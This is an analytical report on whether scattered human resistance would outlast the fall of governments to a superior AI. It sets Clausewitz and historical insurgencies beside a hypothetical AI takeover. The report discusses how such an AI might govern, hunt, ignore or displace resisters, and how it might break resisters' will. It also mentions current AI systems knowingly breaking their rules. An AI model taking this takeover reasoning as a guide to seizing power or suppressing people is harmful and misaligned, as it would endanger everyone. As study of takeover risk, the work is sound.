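# Would scattered human resistance outlast the fall of governments to a superior AI, and would it matter?

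## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Decentralized resistance is continued opposition by many groups that do not depend on a common command. Populations have often kept resisting in this way after their governments fell. Some people who think about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect people to do the same if an AI ever defeated the world's governments. Others think the comparison fails because past conquerors wanted something from the people they conquered, while an AI might have no use for them.

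In this report, a superior AI is an AI system, or many acting together, that can defeat human armed forces and pursues aims its makers did not intend. The scenario begins after such an AI has carried out a takeover, seizing effectively all military and economic power. State collapse has followed, meaning that governments can no longer command forces, collect revenue or give orders that anyone obeys. Large numbers of people are still alive; some have weapons, and some refuse to cooperate. How an AI could get that far is disputed. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that a large set of AIs without bodies should worry us as much as a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization with only an internet connection. This report assumes a takeover, but nothing below depends on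 its being likely.

No such AI exists in late 2026. AI coding agents already do a crucial part of the engineering behind new AI systems, and some current systems knowingly break the rules that should constrain them. Still, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) remains "only a theoretical possibility", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Nobody has observed people resisting a superior AI, so wars, models and forecasts provide only indirect evidence on the question.

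People in this debate tend to make two claims together. Persistence is the claim that some people would go on resisting after governments fell. Strategic relevance is the claim that their resistance would change what the AI can achieve, or how difficult that is. The first can be true without the second. Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda of the Imperial Japanese Army kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, 29 years after Japan surrendered, but this had no effect on who had won the war.

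Persistence also requires much less than strategic relevance. If eight billion people were alive and one in ten thousand refused to give in, there would be 800,000 resisters. This figure doesn't show how long they would last, but it shows that even a tiny rate of refusal would leave many resisters so long as most people survive. To be strategically relevant, the resisters would have to reach something the AI cares about.

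### Clausewitz on what holds an enemy together

Much of the vocabulary for the optimistic case comes from Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon. In *On War*, published posthumously in 1832, he borrowed the idea of a center of gravity from mechanics. It is usually taken to mean the source of an opponent's strength, whose loss would bring the opponent down. For Alexander the Great or Frederick the Great, he wrote, it was the army. In a country split by factions it is mostly the capital, in a small state that relies on a large one it is the protector's army, and in an alliance it is the allies' shared interest. In a popular uprising it is the main leaders and public opinion. He argued that the attacker should find this point, strike it, and keep striking before the enemy can regain balance.

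The usual definition may be wrong. Antulio Echevarria, in *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity* (2003), argued that the American armed services had misread the idea for two decades. Clausewitz never used the German word for "source" when describing a center of gravity. He meant a focal point that holds the other parts together, and it need not be strong (a boomerang's center of gravity lies in the empty air between its arms). Echevarria's best example is the campaign of 1814, when two allied armies were advancing on Napoleon. Blücher's Prussian army was the smaller, but Clausewitz thought Napoleon should have kept attacking it, because Blücher's drive pulled the Austrians along and they would have gone home without him.

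On this reading, an enemy has a center of gravity only if its parts are connected enough to act as one body, so a loosely connected enemy may have none to hit. Echevarria, writing soon after the American invasion of Afghanistan, warned that success there might not bring down al-Qaeda cells in Europe or Singapore. But he thought al-Qaeda did have a center of gravity, in the hatred that united its cells, and that diplomacy and information would do more against it than force.

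### The people in arms

Clausewitz gave popular war a short chapter of its own, Book VI, chapter 26. Modern translators call it "The People in Arms". In the older English version, Clausewitz's *Arming the Nation*, he sets five conditions under which such a war can work:

1. The fighting takes place in the heart of the country.
2. No single catastrophe can decide it.
3. The theatre of war covers a considerable area.
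4. The national character suits it.
5. The country is broken and difficult, because of mountains, woods, marshes or the way people farm it.

He thinks population density matters little, and wealth not much more. Scattered houses help resistance, because an army can punish a village by quartering troops on it or burning it, but cannot easily do that to farms spread over a whole district.

Clausewitz compares the slow working of a popular uprising to evaporation, because its effect depends on the area of contact between the people and the invading army. Armed peasants should avoid the enemy's main force and "only gnaw on the surface and the borders". They rise first where the invader has few troops, and the rising spreads toward his supply roads. He then has to send out small parties to escort convoys and hold bridges and passes, and the peasants can beat these parties. When the peasants lose,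 they scatter and reappear behind him. They must never gather into one solid body, or the enemy will send enough troops to crush it and everyone else will lose heart.

Later writers would call these peasants partisans, irregular fighters operating in territory that a foreign army holds. They are fighting an occupation, in which an outside power controls a territory and has to administer its people. Insurgency is a wider term for any prolonged armed campaign by irregular fighters against whoever holds power in a territory, foreign or not.

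Clausewitz did not think that a people in arms could normally win alone, though people who quote the chapter for encouragement tend to leave out this main restriction. To expel an invader without an army, he thought, they would need a country larger than any in Europe except Russia, or an invader far too small for the ground he had to hold. To avoid "following a phantom", he advised picturing popular war alongside a regular army, under one plan. Small detachments of regular soldiers give the inhabitants the confidence to rise, but if there are too many soldiers, the inhabitants leave the fighting to them. After a lost battle, a rising gives the state time to raise new forces, and it gives time for the attacker to wear himself out or for help to arrive from abroad. Regular armies also fought in his main examples elsewhere in the book, with a British army supporting Spain's resistance to Napoleon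 and Russia's own army fighting in the campaign of 1812.

Only part of this carries over to a takeover. The theatre would be the whole inhabited Earth, which has plenty of space and mountains, but the regular armies would have been defeated and there would be no friendly powers abroad. Resisters would therefore lose the usual form of sanctuary, which is territory, typically across a border, where they can rest, train and receive supplies out of the enemy's reach. They would have to rely on remoteness instead. Clausewitz thought that a popular war could not survive where danger was too constant, and that it needed distant places which one great blow could not reach. His comparison with evaporation raises a further problem. The area of contact depends on the invader as well as on the people, so an AI that kept few garrisons and ran few convoys through inhabited country would give resisters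 very little to attack.

Clausewitz's authority alone settles little here. He called the chapter subjective impressions more than analysis, because popular wars were still rare and few people with long experience of them had written about them. Later writers had many more cases to study.

### The optimistic argument and the reply to it

The optimistic argument reverses Clausewitz's idea. An enemy can disable a government by capturing its capital and destroying its command, because the rest of the government depends on them. In the scenario, the AI has already done this, and the survivors have no capital left to lose. If humanity's remaining strength lies in the population itself, spread over every continent and under nobody's orders, then no single blow can end the war, and the AI must fight thousands of small wars.

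Clausewitz also supports this in an early chapter, where he says a victor has to deal with the enemy's armed forces, country, and will. Even if an invader destroys the army and occupies every province, the war may break out again as long as the people have not submitted. Similarly, American policymakers named public opinion as the center of gravity in the war on terror, according to an essay in Military Strategy Magazine.

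This is a fairly strong case for persistence, with one weak spot. Groups with no common command may still share an expectation that holding out will do some good, and an opponent can attack that expectation everywhere at once without needing a headquarters to target. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on AI risk, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI could do this by making sure everyone saw that those who surrendered lived and those who resisted died.

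The argument does not fully establish that scattered resistance would matter strategically. The lack of connection that protects scattered groups also keeps them from striking a heavy blow, as Clausewitz says of forces so widely dispersed. They can win only by wearing the enemy down. In his theory, a war can end short of total defeat when one side finds success too unlikely or the sacrifices too great, and how much it will sacrifice depends on how much it values its political aim. Resistance then works by making the conqueror sacrifice more than the conquest is worth to it, which is possible only if the conquest requires sacrifices that the resisters can increase.

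The reply to this last step is that an opponent that does not want to rule people has no need to break their will. Human victors care about submission because they want the defeated to do something, such as pay taxes, work, sign a treaty or stop fighting. Patel made the point about colonial wars, just after raising the Taliban as a counterexample to the power of technology. He said a conqueror refrains from killing everyone largely because the population is much of what makes the region valuable, and an AI might have no such reason. Shulman answered that it depends, since AIs that were rivals of one another might be harmed by needless fights. But he did not dispute that an AI might lack the human motive. An AI without that motive would lose nothing it wanted even if resisters kept their will intact for generations.

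This serious objection rules out defiance as a way for people to matter, but they can still matter by doing damage. If they can reach a power line, a mine or a chip factory that the AI depends on, they can disrupt its operations whether or not it cares about their obedience. The objection also assumes that the AI needs nothing from people, which becomes true only at AI self-sufficiency, the point at which an AI can maintain and expand its computers, power and factories without human labour. Before then, the AI needs workers, so their willingness to work matters to it.

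*Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, an essay on the Marine Corps University's website, gives a more general reason for caution about both arguments. It suggests that thinking machines may conceive of war very differently from humans. If that is right, Clausewitz's reasoning about will and sacrifice applies only loosely to the AI's side, and any confident claim about what the AI would not bother to do is doubtful too.

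### Four policies toward resisters

Much of the answer therefore depends on whether the AI governs, hunts, ignores or displaces the people who hold out.

An AI that governs wants something that living people supply, such as labour, local knowledge or quiet. It has to issue orders and see that people follow them, so it is an occupier in the full sense. The history of partisans and insurgents and Clausewitz's mechanism apply most directly to this case, because an administration has offices, roads and collaborators that anyone with a grievance can reach. Of the four policies, this one gives resisters their best chance of strategic relevance.

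Hunting means that the AI treats resisters as a threat and tries to find and kill or capture them, with no interest in running their lives. Persistence is then the hard part, and it depends on how quickly the AI finds people compared with how quickly they hide, move and recruit. The useful evidence comes from surveillance, targeting in recent wars and models of pursuit. A hunt would suggest that the AI saw some danger in the resisters, though it might only mean that hunting now took few resources.

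Resisters whom the AI ignores can persist fairly easily. A band in a valley that the machines never visit can remain a resistance, at least in name, for as long as it can feed itself. Evidence about how insurgents survive an enemy's pursuit is therefore of little use here. It remains unclear whether people whom the AI leaves alone could ever reach anything whose loss would matter to it.

In displacement, the AI need not have any interest in people. It wants land, water or energy, and people lose them as a side effect. Rendall and colleagues regard harm that is a byproduct of some other goal as the most important concern about superintelligence, and they quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an anthill in a valley that engineers are about to flood for hydroelectric power. The nearest human parallels are conquests in which the newcomers wanted territory and had little use for its inhabitants.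 Even persistence is in doubt under displacement, because people can lose the means to live without anyone intending to kill them.

One AI could follow several of these policies, in different places or at different times. It might govern people while it needed workers and stop once it was self-sufficient. It might also ignore a region until its industry expanded there. How soon that happened would depend on the doubling time, which is how long an industrial base takes to double in size. A base that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years, so a valley that was not worth clearing at first could be a building site by then.

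## Case histories of resistance after governments fell

People who expect humanity to fight on after a takeover usually have particular wars in mind, and the table compares eleven of them. Resistance persisted after a government or its army collapsed in the first eight, but hardly began or quickly failed in the last three. Most of the sizes given for the movements are rough, because underground movements keep poor records and their leaders tend to exaggerate.

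| Case | First organised resistance | Size | What sustained it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1870–71 | New government two days after Sedan, new army within weeks | Hundreds of thousands of new troops, tens of thousands of irregulars | Ministries, railways, officers, arms from abroad | Armistice after five months |
| Boer republics, 1900–02 | Before Pretoria fell | About 20,000 still fighting at the end | Two governments in the field, farms, captured arms | Negotiated surrender |
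| Poland, 1939–45 | The day before Warsaw capitulated | Roughly 350,000 members in 1944, few of them armed | Exile government, pre-war officers | Germany crushed the Warsaw rising, then Soviet forces took over |
| Yugoslavia, 1941–45 | About a month (royalist officers), under three months (communists) | Perhaps 800,000 by 1945 | Communist Party, captured Italian arms, British and Soviet help | Communist-led Partisans took power |
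| Soviet partisans, 1941–44 | Within weeks of the German advance | Probably some thousands in late 1941, 60,000 or more by mid-1942 | Red Army, party and secret police | Red Army returned |
| Baltic Forest Brothers, 1944–53 | Within months of the Red Army's return | About 30,000 in Lithuania at the peak, 12,000–13,000 in Latvia over the whole period | Farmers, leftover weapons, hope of a new war | Soviet police wore them down |
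| Iraq, from 2003 | Within weeks | Perhaps 20,000 in 2004 | Dismissed soldiers, looted arms, foreign money and volunteers | Sharp decline in 2007–08, later revival as Islamic State |
| Taliban, 2001–21 | Within months, large by 2006 | Tens of thousands | Surviving leaders, sanctuary in Pakistan | Retook Kabul |
| Germany, 1945 | Before the surrender | About 5,000 planned | State agencies until the surrender | Faded over the next few years |
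| Japan, 1945 | None | Isolated holdouts | Nothing organised | Last holdouts came out in 1974 |
| Panjshir, 2021 | Within days of Kabul's fall | 9,000 by its own count, at most 3,000 professionals | One valley's villages, former soldiers | Lost the valley in about a week, then went on as guerrillas |

Resistance usually began within weeks, and sometimes before the government had finished falling. But few of these movements were fully decentralized, because most had a government, an army or a foreign sponsor behind them.

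### Governments that kept fighting

France still had a state after it lost its emperor and a field army in 1870, and that state raised the armies that kept fighting. On 2 September, Prussia and its German allies captured Emperor Napoleon III and about 104,000 of his soldiers at Sedan. Two days later, politicians in Paris formed a Government of National Defence, which inherited the ministries and the territory the Germans had not reached. In October its interior and war minister, Léon Gambetta, created the Army of the Loire from depot troops, sailors, provincial militia, soldiers from Algeria and francs-tireurs (volunteer irregulars). The new armies fought through the winter and lost. When the government signed an armistice on 28 January 1871, Gambetta wanted to carry on, but nearly all the fighting stopped.

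The Boers had two republics in southern Africa, the South African Republic and the Orange Free State. Britain had taken both capitals by June 1900, but the war went on for almost two more years. Pretorius, in *The Second Anglo-Boer War*, dates the guerrilla phase from September 1900 but finds a transitional phase starting in March of that year, so the Boers were changing their methods before Pretoria fell. Because the Boers lived off their own farms, the British burned the farms, put about 154,000 people in concentration camps, and hunted the remaining fighters with mobile columns and lines of blockhouses. Nearly 28,000 Boers and at least 14,000 Black Africans died in the camps.

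The two governments travelled with their fighters throughout. According to the *Report of the Meeting of the General Representatives Held at Vereeniging*, each republic could still send its president or acting president and its top general to the peace conference in May 1902. The *Minutes of the Meeting of the Special National Representatives at Vereeniging* begin their record of the final session with a letter from the commission that had gone to Pretoria to negotiate. The delegates voted 54 to 6 to accept the British terms. Their resolution, as the New Zealand Herald's *The Boer Conference* (1902) reported it, cited Britain's refusal to negotiate further, the shrinking number of men in the field, the impossibility of recovering prisoners, and the need to save the Boers from dying out as a people.

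About 20,000 fighters then laid down their arms because they had leaders who could tell them to. A conqueror could not make such an agreement with a movement that had no common command. This supports the case that resistance would persist, but it also means resisters could not bargain for anything.

### The Soviet partisans before Moscow restored contact

The Soviet partisans of 1941 are close to a test of how scattered groups work without a state. The Soviet state still existed, but for six months it could barely reach them. *Moscow to Stalingrad*, the US Army's history of this part of the war, covers them in the chapter *The War Behind The Front*.

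The Soviet government seems to have prepared very little for partisan war. Stalin had stopped even limited planning for it after 1937, and Soviet doctrine held that any war would take place on the enemy's soil. On 29 June 1941, a week after the German invasion, Moscow ordered officials near the frontier to create partisan detachments everywhere. Organisers recruited factory and farm workers, often only days before the Germans arrived, and mostly did not join the detachments themselves. German police reported armed bands in the woods that week, but a paper in the CIA's files attributes this fighting to Red Army stragglers and dates spontaneous partisan activity much later.

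One of the best early detachments began with 23 employees of a cardboard factory in eastern Belorussia, under their director, Mihay Shmyrev. The local party secretary and secret police chief suggested the idea and then refused to give him weapons, possibly because they had none. Retreating soldiers handed over some guns the night before the Germans came. In their first action Shmyrev and ten men surprised German cavalrymen bathing in a river. By late August the detachment had grown to 68, but another 38 had deserted or been thrown out for cowardice. Soviet writers later credited it with 27 raids and 200 enemy dead in August and September. Neither the German records nor two captured partisan diaries support anything on that scale. The Germans made their biggest effort against the detachment in September, when 200 soldiers came to the village, fired into the woods and left the same day.

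Nobody knows how many partisans were active at the end of 1941. Communist Party records give about 90,000, but they probably count everyone ever recruited, and their figure for June 1942 is twice that of the partisans' own central staff. In the Soviet Fourth Shock Army's sector, the number grew from 500 to almost 7,500 by the end of March 1942. If growth was similar elsewhere, the 72,000 partisans whom Soviet historians count for that spring would imply only about 5,000 a few months before. This estimate is crude because that sector was unusually easy to reach, but it suggests how small the movement was while it was on its own.

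The Red Army's counteroffensive outside Moscow, which began in December 1941, tore holes in the German front. Weapons and ammunition reached the partisans through one gap near Vitebsk, about twenty miles wide, and grain, cattle and reportedly 25,000 recruits went out to the Soviet side. Soviet army and secret police officers crossed into German-held territory to take command of the partisans and draft local men. One German rear-area commander reported that his district had been almost free of partisans "as long as we were victorious". He thought the Soviet state was regaining control of its people, and he saw no mass patriotic rising.

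Coercion was part of what held the partisan movement together. After breaking up a detachment near Smolensk, German interrogators concluded that its members obeyed mainly because they were terrified of their own commanders. The interrogators had beaten the detachment's leader to death, so the testimony they collected deserves some suspicion. Still, *The War Behind The Front* judges that the movement would probably have withered if Germany had kept the initiative that winter.

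Larger units weren't always better, because they were harder to hide and still lacked the weapons for open battle. P. K. Ponomarenko, the chief of the partisans' central staff, later said that the move toward big formations had helped the Germans. Some of the most damaging attacks came from tiny groups in the towns. Two saboteurs reportedly disabled the water system of the Minsk railways for nearly a month in December 1941, and a group in the rail yards at Orsha is supposed to have derailed 100 military trains in three months. Even if the figures are inflated, the method made sense because the Germans depended on the railways and resisters could work inside them. An AI that still needed human workers would be vulnerable to the same kind of sabotage.

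### Poland, Yugoslavia and the Baltic states

Poland's underground had a government's backing almost from the first day. Officers founded its first organisation on 27 September 1939, a day before Warsaw capitulated, and a government in exile formed in Paris the same week. It later moved to London and commanded the Home Army in Poland from there. Poles also ran secret courts and schools. In August 1944 the Home Army rose in Warsaw, expecting the Red Army to arrive soon. But the Red Army halted across the river, and the Germans crushed the rising in 63 days.

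Yugoslavia's high command surrendered on 17 April 1941. Within a month Colonel Draža Mihailović had gathered officers who rejected the surrender, and in July, soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the Communist Party began its own uprising under Josip Broz Tito. Tito's Partisans held territory, kept Axis divisions busy, and became the government. They took large stocks of arms when Italy surrendered in 1943, received large British supplies after that, and captured Belgrade with the Red Army. Yugoslavia is the strongest wartime example of resisters who changed the outcome in their own country, but their enemy was losing a much larger war elsewhere.

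The Forest Brothers, who fought the Soviet Union in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, were in a position closer to that of survivors of an AI takeover. They went into the woods when the Red Army returned in 1944. Many had served in the old national armies or in German forces. They had no friendly border and no friendly army advancing toward them. British intelligence landed some agents, but Soviet security had penetrated the operation. Farmers fed the fighters, many of whom kept resisting because they expected the West to go to war with the Soviet Union.

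The Baltic partisans lasted about nine years as an organised force. In Latvia they killed some 1,560 people on the Soviet side and lost about 2,400 dead and 5,500 arrested. The Soviet authorities used informers and amnesties against them, and in March 1949 deported some 90,000 people from the three Baltic countries, including many of the families who had been feeding the fighters. This is good evidence that people can persist for years against a ruthless police state with hardly any outside help. It gives little support to the idea that such resistance matters strategically, because Soviet rule continued until 1991 and the partisans contributed little to its end.

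### Iraq and the Taliban

Iraq is the best example here of a resistance that hurt its enemy badly without a common command. Baghdad fell on 9 April 2003. In May the American-led administration dissolved the Iraqi army, leaving hundreds of thousands of trained men without pay in a country full of unguarded ammunition. According to Selden's *Notes from Ground Zero*, the coalition had suffered 952 deaths by 16 June 2004, 694 of them after President Bush proclaimed victory on 1 May 2003.

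The insurgents in Iraq included former officials of the fallen regime, Sunni Islamists and Shia militias, some of whom hated one another. American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein in December 2003, but this made little difference to insurgents who weren't following him, and the deadliest period up to that point came the following April and May. Violence fell steeply only in 2007 and 2008, when the United States sent more troops and many Sunni fighters changed sides. The last American troops left in 2011, and one surviving insurgent group returned as the Islamic State and took Mosul in 2014.

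The insurgents in Iraq had plenty to attack because the Americans were trying to build a government, which required patrols, supply convoys and queues of police recruits. These gave the insurgents the large area of contact that Clausewitz thought a popular war needed. The groups had no common command, but many of their officers and most of their explosives came from the old Iraqi state.

The Taliban took longer to recover. They lost Kandahar, their last major city, in December 2001. *America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues, 2003), a comparison of seven American-led occupations, still classed the fighting in Afghanistan as a low-level campaign, with 30 American combat deaths since the Taliban government fell. Meanwhile, the Taliban's leaders had regrouped in Pakistan, and by 2006 they were attacking in force across the south. The Hudson Institute points out that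 they held more of Afghanistan on 11 September 2021 than they had on the day of the 2001 attacks that provoked the invasion.

The Taliban were the only fallen government in the table to fight their way back to power as an insurgency. People who doubt that technology decides wars are right to cite this case. But the Taliban had sanctuary across a border, and the Americans could go home, whereas an AI would have nowhere else to withdraw to.

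### Germany, Japan and Panjshir

Germany planned its resistance before it fell, but the plans produced very little. In 1944 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered the creation of Werwolf, a force to operate behind Allied lines. On 22 April 1945 Hitler called for constant attacks on the enemy's rear and for partisan warfare (Hitler, *Chancellor Hitler's Order to His Western Armies Concerning Guerrilla Warfare*, 1945).

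Some Nazis did resist the Allies, contrary to what earlier historians had written. Biddiscombe (1990), in *The last ditch*, his doctoral thesis on the Werwolf, documents blown-up bridges, sniping and the murder of Germans who worked with the Allies. He estimates that a thousand or more people died, including those killed in reprisals. But the attacks failed to disrupt the advancing armies, and *America's Role in Nation-Building* puts American combat deaths in Germany after the surrender at zero.

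The Werwolf failed partly through incompetence, as rival Nazi agencies fought over it. Its commanders, like Clausewitz, saw guerrillas as helpers of a regular army, so they made almost no plans for fighting on after the army was gone. Above all, few Germans supported it. Biddiscombe estimates that 10 to 15 percent did. Civilians plundered its supply dumps or reported them to the occupiers, partly because they feared reprisals. Allied troops did destroy all or part of several towns after attacks by guerrillas or civilian gunmen. In western Germany, hardly anyone wanted to slow the Western armies, because only they could keep the Red Army out.

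The Werwolf's main effect may have been to make the occupation harsher. General Eisenhower expected guerrilla fighting, and in 1944 he asked his superiors to release his forces from responsibility for keeping German public services running. The occupiers imposed curfews, restricted travel and banned meetings of more than five people. Resistance can therefore affect a conqueror's policy without helping anyone. An AI might hunt people it would otherwise have ignored if it expected trouble from them.

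Japan had far more men who could have fought on, but the institutions that could have led a guerrilla war prevented one. At the surrender, some 4 million armed troops were in the home islands and about 3.5 million more were overseas. Emperor Hirohito announced the surrender by radio on 15 August 1945, after a group of officers had tried and failed to stop the broadcast. Members of the royal family travelled to China and elsewhere to oversee the surrender of the armies there. The cabinet, parliament and civil service kept working, as *America's Role in Nation-Building* describes, and the renamed army and navy ministries disbanded their own forces.

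The defenders of Afghanistan's Panjshir valley wanted to fight on after Kabul fell to the Taliban on 15 August 2021. The assault on the valley began on 30 August, according to FDD's Long War Journal (2021), and by 6 September the Taliban had raised their flag over its main town. Antonio Giustozzi explains why the Taliban advanced so quickly in *The Lessons Not Learned*, a commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute. The Panjshiris had planned to block the one good road and trap Taliban vehicles on it, as they had once done to Soviet columns. But the Taliban sent hundreds of men over the mountains from several sides, and when a column of 250 vehicles entered the valley, its fighters left the road and spread out. Most of the defenders were village militiamen, and some of them surrendered or made deals as the fighting reached their homes.

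After Panjshir fell, the National Resistance Front, which had led the valley's defence, claimed to have moved to guerrilla war in the mountains. RANE's *What's Next for the Afghan Resistance After the Fall of Panjshir* (2021) suggests that this was partly because the front could not form a cohesive force. The Hudson Institute, which favours the front, later said it was still fighting in Panjshir and a dozen other provinces. The front has persisted, but the Taliban still govern the country.

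### Testing the usual explanations

Orders to surrender probably work best when they permit people to do what they already want to do. Such an order is the simplest explanation for why people stop resisting, and it fits Japan well, but Yugoslavia's commanders surrendered too, and much of the country was in revolt within three months. Germans received contradictory instructions. Hitler told them to wage partisan war, while his successor, Admiral Dönitz, told them to cooperate with the Western Allies. A British intelligence note attached to *Address by Admiral Doenitz* reports that they followed Dönitz's instructions scrupulously.

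Onoda, the Japanese holdout on Lubang, dismissed leaflets about the surrender as enemy forgeries. He came out only when his former commander relieved him of duty in person. A superior AI might force every government to order a surrender, or forge the orders. Many people would probably obey, but anyone who knew how easily the AI could forge an order would have the same reason as Onoda to ignore one.

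Exhaustion clearly helped limit resistance in Japan and Germany after their defeat in 1945. *America's Role in Nation-Building* describes the Japanese as tired of war and beaten into submission, and suggests that quicker, less bloody victories are followed by harder occupations. Biddiscombe describes Germans who worked ten hours a day and spent the rest of their time queuing for food. As late as 1947, British intelligence thought that cold and hunger kept them from resisting. But Poles and Yugoslavs were hungry too, and their resistance grew during the war as they had more reason to think Germany would lose.

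The same book also emphasises troop numbers, because American casualties were highest where occupation forces were thinnest. Japan fits this pattern poorly, because the occupiers suffered no combat deaths there even though the ratio of troops to inhabitants was much lower than in Germany, Bosnia or Kosovo. The United States had about 355,000 troops in Japan at the end of 1945, or roughly five for every thousand inhabitants.

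In several cases, the victor's terms help to explain whether people resisted. Giustozzi notes that Taliban rule changed little in the villages of Panjshir, while resistance risked getting them destroyed. When the Taliban themselves fell in December 2001, their leaders discussed laying down their arms in return for an amnesty, and Washington refused to give one to Mullah Omar, the head of the movement. But bad terms don't reliably produce resistance. People in the Soviet zone of Germany hated their occupiers, yet Biddiscombe thinks that the troops' savagery largely paralysed them. A superior AI could offer very good terms or very bad ones, and either might keep most people quiet.

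Outside help is the factor that best matches the outcomes. People can resist for years with little of it, as the Forest Brothers and the Boers did, but the movements that won all had an allied army nearby or a sanctuary over the border. Help did not guarantee victory, as Poland shows, and Iraq's insurgents achieved a good deal with modest help. The pattern still counts against the optimistic argument, because no state would remain to provide help after a takeover.

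### Why famous cases mislead

These wars are well known because something memorable happened in them, so they can't show how often resistance follows a collapse or how often it works. Successful movements write histories and put up monuments, while small failures are forgotten. The Germans destroyed most of the Werwolf's records, and until Biddiscombe searched the archives, one historian could claim that Germany "did not produce a single saboteur". Resistance may therefore persist more often than the famous cases suggest, but matter strategically less often.

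The conquerors in these cases are unrepresentative too. Nearly all of them wanted to govern the population or at least use its labour, and a list of wars of extermination and settlement would look different. Several also had to worry about voters, budgets or other enemies, and resisters could wait for these pressures to wear the conqueror down.

In all eleven cases, at least one state survived. Poles waited for the Allies, and Lithuanians waited for a third world war. Giustozzi complained that even the Panjshiris, after everything that had happened in Afghanistan, still aimed their tweets at Western countries and India in the hope of rescue. We therefore can't infer from these wars how long people would keep fighting if they knew that no outside help was coming.

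## Statistical studies of how often resistance starts, lasts and succeeds

Researchers can reduce the influence of famous cases by setting a selection rule in advance, collecting every case that meets it, and only then counting outcomes. Political scientists have done this for military occupations and guerrilla wars going back to the early nineteenth century. Most of them were studying why powerful states lose, rather than whether a defeated population will resist, so we can infer less about a takeover from their figures.

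### How often occupied populations resist

Estimating how often resistance starts requires a list of defeated populations that includes those that did not resist. Simon Collard-Wexler used such a list in his doctoral research on violent resistance to foreign occupation. Columbia University's *Student Bio* of him puts the number of military occupations since 1900 at over 160. Anthony Marcum's dissertation, *To Dictate the Peace* (2015), lists 137 occupations that followed wars between states from 1815 to 2003, while David Edelstein lists only 24 completed or long-running ones over almost the same period. Any estimated rate of resistance therefore depends heavily on which list is used. None of the three can show how people respond to a victor that has no use for them.

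Edelstein's *Occupational Hazards* (2004) has the shortest list of occupations because its definition is the strictest. He counts only cases in which the occupier intended from the start to leave and hand power back. This excludes colonies, annexations, the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe after 1945, and German-held France, since Germany meant to keep control there. He judged whether each occupation secured the occupier's long-term interests at a reasonable cost. Seven succeeded, four had mixed results and thirteen failed.

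Several of those thirteen occupations failed for reasons that had little to do with resistance. The Allied occupation of the Rhineland after the First World War failed because the occupiers disagreed with one another. American soldiers had arrived there expecting hatred and found hardly any. The Soviet occupation of eastern Austria counts as a failure because Austrian voters rejected communism. In South Korea, by contrast, the Americans met a good deal of popular resistance and still achieved a mixed result.

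Edelstein's explanation of the successes is more useful here. Five of seven occupations succeeded where the population wanted help rebuilding after a war, while eleven of thirteen failed where it needed no such help. A shared outside threat mattered even more, with six successes and one mixed result in seven cases. But all seven cases date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War, so the effect of the threat is hard to separate from everything else that was unusual about those years. Edelstein thought the numbers too small for a standard significance test and called his codings "inherently subjective", though he believed changing the marginal ones would not alter his conclusions.

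If these patterns held after a takeover, some would discourage resistance and others would encourage it. Survivors in wrecked cities might depend on the AI for food and electricity, which would make many of them reluctant to fight it. But Edelstein found that occupiers have an easier time when people believe the occupation will end, and a superior AI could hardly promise that.

### Who wins, and how long it takes

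The best-known figures on how often weak sides beat strong ones come from Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), which covers wars in which one side had at least ten times the power of the other. A French Ministry of Defence reading note of the same title (2013) reproduces his results by half-century. The stronger side won 88 percent of the wars in 1800–1849, 80 percent in 1850–1899, 65 percent in 1900–1949 and 49 percent in 1950–1999. Over the whole period, the stronger side won about 70 percent.

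Arreguín-Toft thought strategy was the explanation. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one, such as guerrilla war, targets its will to keep fighting. He argued that the strong tend to win when both sides use the same kind of strategy, and that the weak do better when the strategies differ, regardless of weapons or type of government.

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson objected that his data mix guerrilla wars with conventional wars and urban revolts, which may have different causes. They thought the ten-to-one cutoff was arbitrary. They also pointed out that his initial test was a cross-tabulation, which can't rule out that terrain, type of government or the exact balance of power affected both the strategy and the result.

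*Rage against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) is the most thorough of these studies. It covers 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, all of which involved guerrilla tactics and at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side. Lyall and Wilson coded a war as a win for the state if the state crushed the insurgents or conceded nothing, a draw if it gave in to some of their demands, and a loss if it gave in to nearly all of them. They count the Boer War of 1899–1902 as a win and the American war in Vietnam as a loss.

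The study found a reversal much like Arreguín-Toft's. Great powers won nearly 81 percent of their wars against insurgents before the First World War, but only 40 percent afterwards. The rate for weaker states fell from 80 percent to 33 percent. The wars that states did not win include draws, so counting them all as insurgent victories would overstate how often insurgents got what they wanted.

Lyall and Wilson attribute much of the change to mechanisation. Nineteenth-century armies foraged for food and learned a lot about the local people while doing so, whereas soldiers in armoured vehicles learn much less. They measured mechanisation by the number of soldiers per vehicle in the year before each war. The table gives their main estimates for 1918–2005, each as the proportional change in the state's chance of winning when other factors are held constant.

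| Change in conditions | Change in the state's chance of winning | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the least to the most mechanised army | −50 percent | −89 to −7 percent |
| Insurgents gain both foreign aid and a neighbouring sanctuary | −87 percent | −119 to −52 percent |
| The state is a foreign occupier | −59 percent | −86 to −27 percent |

A chance cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so the interval for outside support is best read as showing a large effect of uncertain size. The estimate for mechanisation is even less precise. After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the others won 41 of 103. But governments probably send helicopters to wars that are going badly or were hard from the outset, which would produce the same pattern even if helicopters did no harm.

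To examine the mechanism, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04. The lightly equipped 101st Air Assault Division ran 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The task force built around the heavily armoured 4th Infantry Division had 75 percent more soldiers but averaged 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles. The 101st learned more and did better. The comparison is limited because the 4th Division's area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace and the home of many of his generals, and because one of the researchers had served in the campaign as a divisional chief of plans. Lyall and Wilson call the evidence suggestive.

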